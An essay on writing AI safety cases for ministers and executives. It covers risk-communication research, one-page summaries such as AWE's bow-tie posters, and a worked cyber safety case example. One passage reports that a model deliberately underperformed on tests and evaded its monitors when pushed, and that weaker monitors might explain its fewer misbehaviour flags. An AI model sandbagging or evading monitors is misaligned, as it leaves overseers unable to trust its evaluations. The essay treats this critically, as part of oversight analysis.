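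On the BBC website, 1,531 readers rated a real article about unemployment. One version gave the rate as "an estimated 3.9% (between 3.7% and 4.1%)". Its readers noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as readers who saw only 3.9%. The word "estimated" on its own had no clear effect, so a reviewer who relies on it may not alert readers to the uncertainty.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, a later paper with two further studies, confirms that a vague verbal warning lowers trust in the information more than a range does. The warning reduced trust in the source in only one of the studies. The paper advises against replacing a known range with a general statement such as "there is some uncertainty around this figure".

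People who are given a range may not grasp how wide it is. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved the range for some people and doubled it for others. This made no statistically significant difference to how uncertain people thought the figure was, though only narrowly (p = 0.055). METR put GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon between 13 and 11,400 hours in one estimate and between 5 and 40 hours in another. A minister might likewise not realise how much less METR knew in the first case, so the reviewer would need to explain that the first range is too wide to support a decision.

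These experiments dealt with uncertainty about a measured quantity, such as the number of unemployed people. Doubts about a safety case are often about the quality of the evidence, such as whether a test resembled real conditions, and a reviewer may not be able to express them honestly as a range. Van der Bles and colleagues left that kind of uncertainty to future research. A reviewer who can't give a range can still name the specific doubt, which is more informative than a general warning, though the effect on trust could differ from what the experiments found.

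### From these readers to ministers

The evidence on framing and charts comes mostly from patients and the public, and the evidence on trust entirely from the public. Craig found that most reviews of risk communication were about health and were biased towards North American and European studies. The participants most like government executives were in the experiments by Friedman and his colleagues. In the 2017 study of words and numbers, 62% of the officials were American officers at about the rank of colonel, and the rest were foreign officers and civilians from intelligence and other agencies. More than 95% of those invited took part, so the results do not come only from officials who were especially keen to participate.

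None of these experiments tested ministers or agency heads as a group, and none used evidence about the safety of an AI system. Friedman and colleagues found that officials and the public generally reacted to their scenarios in similar ways, which is some reason to expect results from the public to apply to ministers and agency heads. However, percentages clearly lowered support across all three scenarios among the public but not among the War College officials. Like the Danish councillors, the participants had no adviser to ask.

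## Writing the safety case for an executive reader

Research on framing, numbers and charts can improve individual lines of a briefing, but a minister deciding about an AI model needs a whole document. Barrett and colleagues proposed several parts of such a document in 2025, and engineers who write safety cases for aircraft and nuclear sites have tried out others.

### The parts of the document

A document for an executive should start with the decision and the options. Barrett and colleagues give an example with only two options, to approve deployment or not. Governments have others. At the US government's request, for example, OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners. An executive who can only approve or refuse may approve a model despite a serious doubt, because refusal seems too drastic.

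Haddon-Cave passed on advice from John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, in his speech to the nuclear industry, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017). Organisations normally put systems into service with limitations, so a safety case should argue that the risks are under control, not that the system is safe, and should show which risks still need work. An executive can then make approval conditional on that work.

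Next comes the top-level claim, such as "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk", which an executive cannot act on without knowing what counts as unacceptable. Buhl and colleagues use that wording interchangeably with "safe enough", which is no more precise. Barrett and colleagues suggest defining unacceptable risk as more than an X% chance of losing over $Y billion, or of more than Z deaths per million people.

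This template still needs a period of time. A 1% chance per year amounts to

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 0.049

or almost 5% over five years. A developer who means "per year" and a minister who assumes "in total" would have different risks in mind. The definition also has to settle whether to count every attack that involves the model, or only the extra damage that attackers could not have done without it. Much of the dispute over Fable 5's jailbreak was about that extra damage.

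Choosing X, Y and Z is mostly a political decision. Feakins and colleagues write that regulators, users and developers have to decide how much remaining risk they will tolerate. If the developer chose the numbers itself, the executive who signs is approving the threshold as well as the model, and the document should make that plain. Bloomfield and Rushby would also include the number in the claim where possible, so that the argument has to justify it.

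Barrett and colleagues propose showing the support for the claim in a chart with four factors: the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, scientific agreement and quantified confidence. They consider scientific agreement high when outside parties with different incentives, such as regulators, have reviewed the case thoroughly. Their example shows low quantified confidence, which they think is realistic for a cyber safety case today, and they expect the executive to ask why it is low.

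Four ratings are better than one score, which can let strong evidence hide a gap in the argument. But three of the factors have no scale, so one reviewer's "good" may be another's "moderate". An executive might also average the ratings and treat three good ones and a poor one as a pass, although a single failed step can leave the claim unsupported. A sentence explaining the lowest rating would help to prevent this mistake.

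The open defeaters, the doubts that nobody has yet settled, should come after the chart. Reviewers may refute a doubt or uphold it. If they uphold it, the developer has to change the system or the argument. If they do neither, somebody has to accept it as a residual doubt. Feakins and colleagues explain that in safety-critical industries a "risk owner" decides whether to accept a remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. British regulation lets the owner stop when the cost of further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

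The executive's decision requires an estimate of the possible harm and its likelihood. Barrett and colleagues found that for new types of cyberattack there may be no convincing way to estimate these, because nobody can foresee what the attacks would do. The safety case should then tell the executive that nobody can assess the uncertainty, rather than rate it "low", which would be misleading.

A sentencing statement gives the reviewer's verdict. In the form Barrett and colleagues take from Bloomfield and Rushby, the reviewer judges that the system satisfies the claim and says why that judgement can be trusted. The reviewer affirms that they understand the system and how important the decision is, can follow the reasoning from evidence to claim, and have looked for doubts and biases. They also say whether the evidence is sufficient and what could disprove the claim.

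The possible disproof is probably the most useful item for an executive. "I would change my mind if the company failed to detect a staged attack within a day" describes a test the executive can ask for. However, the form's opening line assumes a favourable verdict. A better form would offer "supports the claim", "does not support it" and "cannot tell" from the start. It would also state how much access the reviewer had and name the reviewer's employer, so the executive can judge the reviewer's interests.

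Finally, the document should list the conditions that would void the case. Some are changes to the model, such as new tools or abilities. Others are outside circumstances that the developer does not control, which give rise to what Barrett and colleagues call "contextual doubt". Each condition should describe something a non-specialist could notice. An executive can find out whether a company has connected its model to the internet, but may not recognise "a shift in the deployment distribution".

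### Six drafting rules

Haddon-Cave recommended six rules for military safety cases, which form the acronym SHAPED. His speech does not define each rule, but he listed a dozen common shortcomings that show what he meant. The last column of the table below applies the rules to a summary for an executive making a decision about AI.

| Rule | What Haddon-Cave objected to | In a summary about AI |
|---|---|---|
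| Succinct | Repetitive detail, often there to justify an invoice | One page, with references to the full case |
| Home-grown | Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft | The staff who run the monitoring check the description of it |
| Accessible | Aircrew and engineers who did not know the Nimrod's case existed | The executive and the operating staff can both find the current version |
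| Proportionate | Equal attention to trivial and catastrophic hazards | Doubts that could change the decision come first |
| Easy to understand | Obscure language | Ordinary words, each with one meaning throughout |
| Document-lite | Paperwork that sat on a shelf once finished | Staff update the page when the system changes |

Using each word with only one meaning is harder than it sounds. Barrett and colleagues warn that "uplift", the help a model gives an attacker, may have a stricter meaning in an argument's main claim than in the claims supporting it. A summary that uses the stricter meaning but relies on evidence for the looser one will overstate what the tests showed.

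Haddon-Cave's "home-grown" rule is the hardest to transfer. He wanted the regulator and the armed services to write safety cases themselves instead of leaving them to industry. Few governments have the staff or access to do this for a frontier model, so the developer will probably have to write the full case. But the technical reviewer could write the executive's page, which would be much less work and would give the developer less control over what the executive reads.

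Short documents also have some older support. Haddon-Cave quotes Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, as saying that a safety case need not contain every detail of the risk assessment. It was enough to identify the methods and where to find the details.

### The safety case on a page

The Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, has put these rules into practice. *Safety Case on a Page*, by AWE's Sally Forbes, describes a poster called a SCOAP that hangs on a facility's wall and summarises the main hazards and safety controls. AWE had produced over a hundred of these posters by the time she wrote.

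Most of the information is in a "bow-tie" diagram. The knot in the middle represents a hazardous event, such as a leak from a container, at the moment when staff lose control. The left side shows the event's possible causes and the controls meant to prevent it, and the right side shows its consequences and the controls meant to limit them. The rest of the poster has photographs of the equipment, a list of hazards and operating rules, and a box that records which version of the safety case the poster summarises. The person in charge of the process signs the box, and AWE reissues the poster when someone else takes over.

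AWE chose the bow-tie because a 2008 report for Britain's workplace safety regulator had recommended it for helping workers understand major hazards, and because the front-line workers and other staff AWE consulted judged it the easiest format to understand. Their opinion is useful, but the Dutch research on breast cancer charts showed that people can feel well informed by a chart that leaves out information.

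The posters are mainly for operators, who know the plant and stand beside it. Forbes says committees can also use them as an executive summary and regulators to get to know a site, but gives no evidence of how well they work for either. A minister has no machine to look at, so the photographs would have no equivalent on a page about AI.

The bow-tie would still be useful for the cyber argument. If the hazardous event is a new type of attack that uses the model, then detecting the attack, revising the safety case and taking the model offline belong on the right-hand side. The left-hand side of this fragment is empty because none of its controls would prevent the attack. An executive could see this at once from the diagram, but might mistake a sentence about taking the model offline within seven days for a description of prevention.

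### The cyber argument on one page

A one-page version of the seven-element fragment could look like this. The ratings and the two doubts come from Barrett and colleagues. The options, the absence of outside review, the verdict and the voiding conditions are invented for illustration.

| Part | Text for the minister |
|---|---|
| Decision | Allow general release; allow release to vetted users only; delay until the company repeats its detection test; or refuse |
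| Claim | If someone uses the model for a new type of cyberattack, the company will detect the attack and take the model offline within seven days |
| Limits of the claim | It does not cover preventing the attack or the damage done before shutdown |
| Evidence | Weakest for detecting every new attack within a day (60% confidence). It is also uncertain whether the shutdown test resembled a real emergency (70%) |
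| Argument | The deadlines add up only if no time passes between steps. Nobody has shown that seven days is fast enough to keep losses acceptable |
| Agreement | No outside body has reviewed the case |
| Overall confidence | 17%. This measures support for the claim and is not the chance of an attack |
| Open doubts | Past attacks have gone unnoticed for many weeks. Pressure to keep a system running has led people to ignore shutdown procedures |
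| Reviewer's verdict | Does not support the claim. I would reconsider if the company detected unfamiliar attacks within a day in a test designed by outsiders |
| Void if | The model gains new tools, the monitoring changes, or a shutdown drill takes more than a day |

Besides hiding that detection is the weakest link, the 17% on its own would give the minister no idea of what more work could achieve. The product method can answer that question:

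| Change to the case | Total |
|---|---|
| None | 0.17 |
| Refute the doubt about ignored shutdowns | 0.20 |
| Refute the doubt about unnoticed attacks | 0.25 |
| Refute both doubts | 0.28 |
| Make the detection evidence certain, change nothing else | 0.29 |

Refuting the doubt about unnoticed attacks would raise the rating for detection from 0.6 to 0.85, which would help more than refuting the other doubt. But even perfect evidence of detection would leave the case weak, because the shutdown step is nearly as fragile. Combined with its assumption, that step has a confidence of 0.56, compared with 0.48 for detection. If a summary named only the weakest link, readers could think that fixing it would be enough.

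The doubts may also turn out to be right. In their example, Barrett and colleagues put the chance that reviewers will uphold the doubt about unnoticed attacks at 0.75, and the doubt about shutdowns at 0.65. If the two are independent, the chance of refuting both is at most

0.25 × 0.35 ≈ 0.09

so a developer who promised the minister a total of 0.28 after a little more work would probably be wrong.

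Barrett and colleagues use these figures to decide which doubt to investigate first. With equal weights, their formula is

priority = (chance that the doubt is right + gain in the total if it is refuted) ÷ effort

With invented effort ratings of 0.6 and 0.8, the doubt about unnoticed attacks scores (0.75 + 0.08) ÷ 0.6 ≈ 1.38, and the doubt about shutdowns scores (0.65 + 0.03) ÷ 0.8 = 0.85. The gain is too small to affect either score much. Barrett and colleagues advise checking how much the weights change the order. A minister does not need the scores but should know which doubt the developer will tackle first and when to expect an answer.

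### What developers publish now

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra is fairly close to a page written for executives. It has seven numbered points in fewer than 1,000 words, and each point starts with its conclusion. It reports that Astra has reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's framework and explains what this means in practice. OpenAI put the overview at the front of the model's full system card.

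In one of the seven points, OpenAI is frank about its doubts. It reports that Astra's "monitorability" has fallen, meaning a monitor has more trouble detecting misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning. When testers pushed the model to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected.

The overview does not connect this doubt to its other findings, so an executive would have to notice the possible connection unaided. In a simulation using more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the flags came from monitors that caught 90% of Sol's misbehaviour but only 45% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if both models misbehaved equally often. OpenAI has some reason to reject this explanation, because its evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which the model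 was told to evade monitoring.

The overview also does not define "safe enough". Most of its points compare Astra with an earlier, less capable model, but Astra could behave better than that model and still not be safe enough. OpenAI does not put a number on its confidence in its conclusions. The overview uses "significant" or "significantly" ten times, twice as often as the Columbia slide that Tufte criticised. It includes no reviewer's verdict and no conditions that would void its conclusions. Because it announces a release, the reader has no decision to make.

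OpenAI's September post on safety cases offers guidelines for training rather than a safety case for a particular model. In it, OpenAI admits that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. Some of the proposals could still serve as conditions that would void a safety case. According to The Indian Express, OpenAI wants developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested and to set thresholds that would block further progress. In November, OpenAI added that models need a safety review before each new stage and that its internal advisory group "may" review the company's conclusions, so an executive should ask whether the group did.

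Anthropic's system cards can be very long. AllThings.How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* reports that the card for that model is 232 pages. The cards begin with an executive summary, which often expresses confidence in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates its "alignment risk", the risk that the model acts against its developers' intentions, as "very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models", a phrase that does not show how much higher.

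Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies partly on a comparison with Fable 5, a more capable model whose alignment risk the company had also rated very low. This shortcut is reasonable for a specialist who knows both models, but an executive would have to look up the evidence on Fable 5 elsewhere. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers two versions of one model with different safeguards, so the reader must also check which version each finding is about.

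Specialists may prefer longer documents. The commentator thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" after reading two of Anthropic's. Technical reviewers need detail that executives have no time to read, so a developer should publish both a full report and a page for executives that refers to it.

### Bias, drift and persuasion

In 2011 the engineer Nancy Leveson argued that safety cases invite confirmation bias. A team that sets out to show that a system is safe will tend to look for supporting evidence and explain away contrary evidence. Haddon-Cave made a similar complaint about military safety cases, which he called self-fulfilling prophecies.

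He proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" so that writers would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence reviewed and rejected the idea. A new name would probably have changed little if the same people had written the document with the same incentives.

Barrett and colleagues accept that developers will be biased and propose to balance them with challengers whose job is to find flaws. They compare this to a court, where the prosecution and defence each argue one side. Challengers inside the company go first, followed by outsiders. They cite the example of an external review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch.

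This is a good answer to the bias, but the comparison with a court shows its limits. A fair trial requires both sides to see the evidence, but outside reviewers of AI models often have only a few days and restricted access. An executive, unlike a judge, may also be unable to follow the arguments and simply prefer the more fluent side. Giving the challenger a fixed share of the executive's page, in words the developer cannot edit, would at least ensure that the executive receives the objections.

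Leveson also questioned whether safety cases work at all. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites her among critics who see no robust evidence for them as a method of regulation. Habli and colleagues support safety cases, but concede that organisations adopt them on "face validity", because they look as though they should work. The evidence for a page written for executives is no better so far.

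Summaries can also differ from the full case. Haddon-Cave cites Kelly's example of a diagram containing the claim that the developer has acceptably mitigated every hazard, although the hazard log it refers to is less clear. A summary can become outdated too. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 six days after publication to say that one test had no token limit, rather than a limit of a million tokens (pieces of text). OpenAI revised some of Astra's results 19 days after release and a week later added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on the model. The original overview does not mention these agents.

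If the number in AWE's version box differs from that of the current safety case, the executive knows to ask for a new summary page. Writing the summary can also improve the full case. Forbes reports that AWE's staff, while making posters, found equipment that supported safety but was missing from the safety case. They also found measures in the case that people probably wouldn't have used in the accident they were meant for.

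The worry that plain writing persuades more than it informs is harder to answer. Readers accept a confident sentence more easily than a tangled one, whether or not it is true, and diagrams have the same problem. Kelly warned that complex, coloured diagrams "dazzle" people and make writers and readers overconfident. Barrett and colleagues praise software that colours each part of an argument according to its confidence. The colours could help a reviewer find weak points, but they might also make invented numbers look like measurements.

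Stating the doubts as plainly as the claim is a better precaution than writing obscurely, since the Nimrod's hazards went unnoticed in long technical reports. For example, "The company can take the model offline within seven days" should appear next to "nobody has shown that it can detect the attack in time", in the same type size.

### Trusting a reviewer or questioning one

Some people would object that an executive does not need such a page. Ministers rely on auditors without checking the accounts, and could likewise rely on a technical reviewer who is competent, independent and accountable for mistakes. This would save time and avoid the danger that an executive who has learned a little will overrule specialists. It also fits what most executives already do.

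A signature alone, however, does not make a reviewer accountable. QinetiQ signed off work on the Nimrod that it had not read. A reviewer has a stronger reason to be careful if the sentencing statement is public, a second reviewer checks a sample of cases, and a reviewer who makes a serious omission loses future work. Even then, the executive has to weigh the risk against the model's benefits, which requires knowing the options and the threshold.

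The opposite answer is that executives should learn enough to question a safety case themselves. Kelly listed an "imbalance of skills" among the common traps, because organisations find people to write a case but too few to challenge it. Barrett and colleagues think the most realistic aim may be a detailed understanding of the risks shared by developers and regulators, instead of a trusted number. An executive needs some technical knowledge to share that understanding.

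Some good questions require little technical knowledge. Barrett and colleagues recommend a "pre-mortem", in which the team imagines that the safety case has failed and asks for the most likely reason. An executive could put the same question to the developer and the reviewer separately and compare their answers. If the developer blames clever attackers and the reviewer blames slow monitoring, the executive can discuss that difference before signing.

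But learning to judge the answers in depth would take years, and many ministers do not stay in one post that long. Relying on an accountable reviewer is therefore the better general policy for technical questions, if the government has one. If it doesn't, a few hours of training won't replace one. The head of a specialist regulator, who will see many safety cases, has more reason than a minister to learn how to examine one critically.

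### Testing the page on readers

Barrett and colleagues call for tests of whether visual summaries work. A reader should understand the main message and key figures without other material, and the summary should help the reader make an informed decision. They favour a randomised trial with different groups of readers, supported by focus groups or usability studies, and would exclude the summary's designers from the feedback rounds. They also quote US Food and Drug Administration guidance that advises revising or dropping a communication that fails such an evaluation.

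A trial should measure whether readers can tell sound safety cases from flawed ones, not just how often they approve them. Suppose readers of an ordinary summary approve 60% of sound cases and 40% of flawed ones, while readers of a new page approve 80% and 60%. The new page has made readers more willing to approve, but no better at telling the two apart. To test for this, researchers would need some safety cases with faults that specialists had agreed on beforehand.

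The trial would not have to be very large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct answers from 50% to 70%, at the usual standard of statistical significance, each group would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ 0.2² ≈ 90

readers. No government has 180 ministers and agency heads to spare, but researchers could recruit senior officials from several countries, as Friedman and his colleagues recruited officers at the National War College.

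Barrett and colleagues did not run such a trial on their own chart. Forbes reports favourable feedback from AWE's staff but no trial of the posters. A developer or a ministry may have tested a page on executives without publishing the results.
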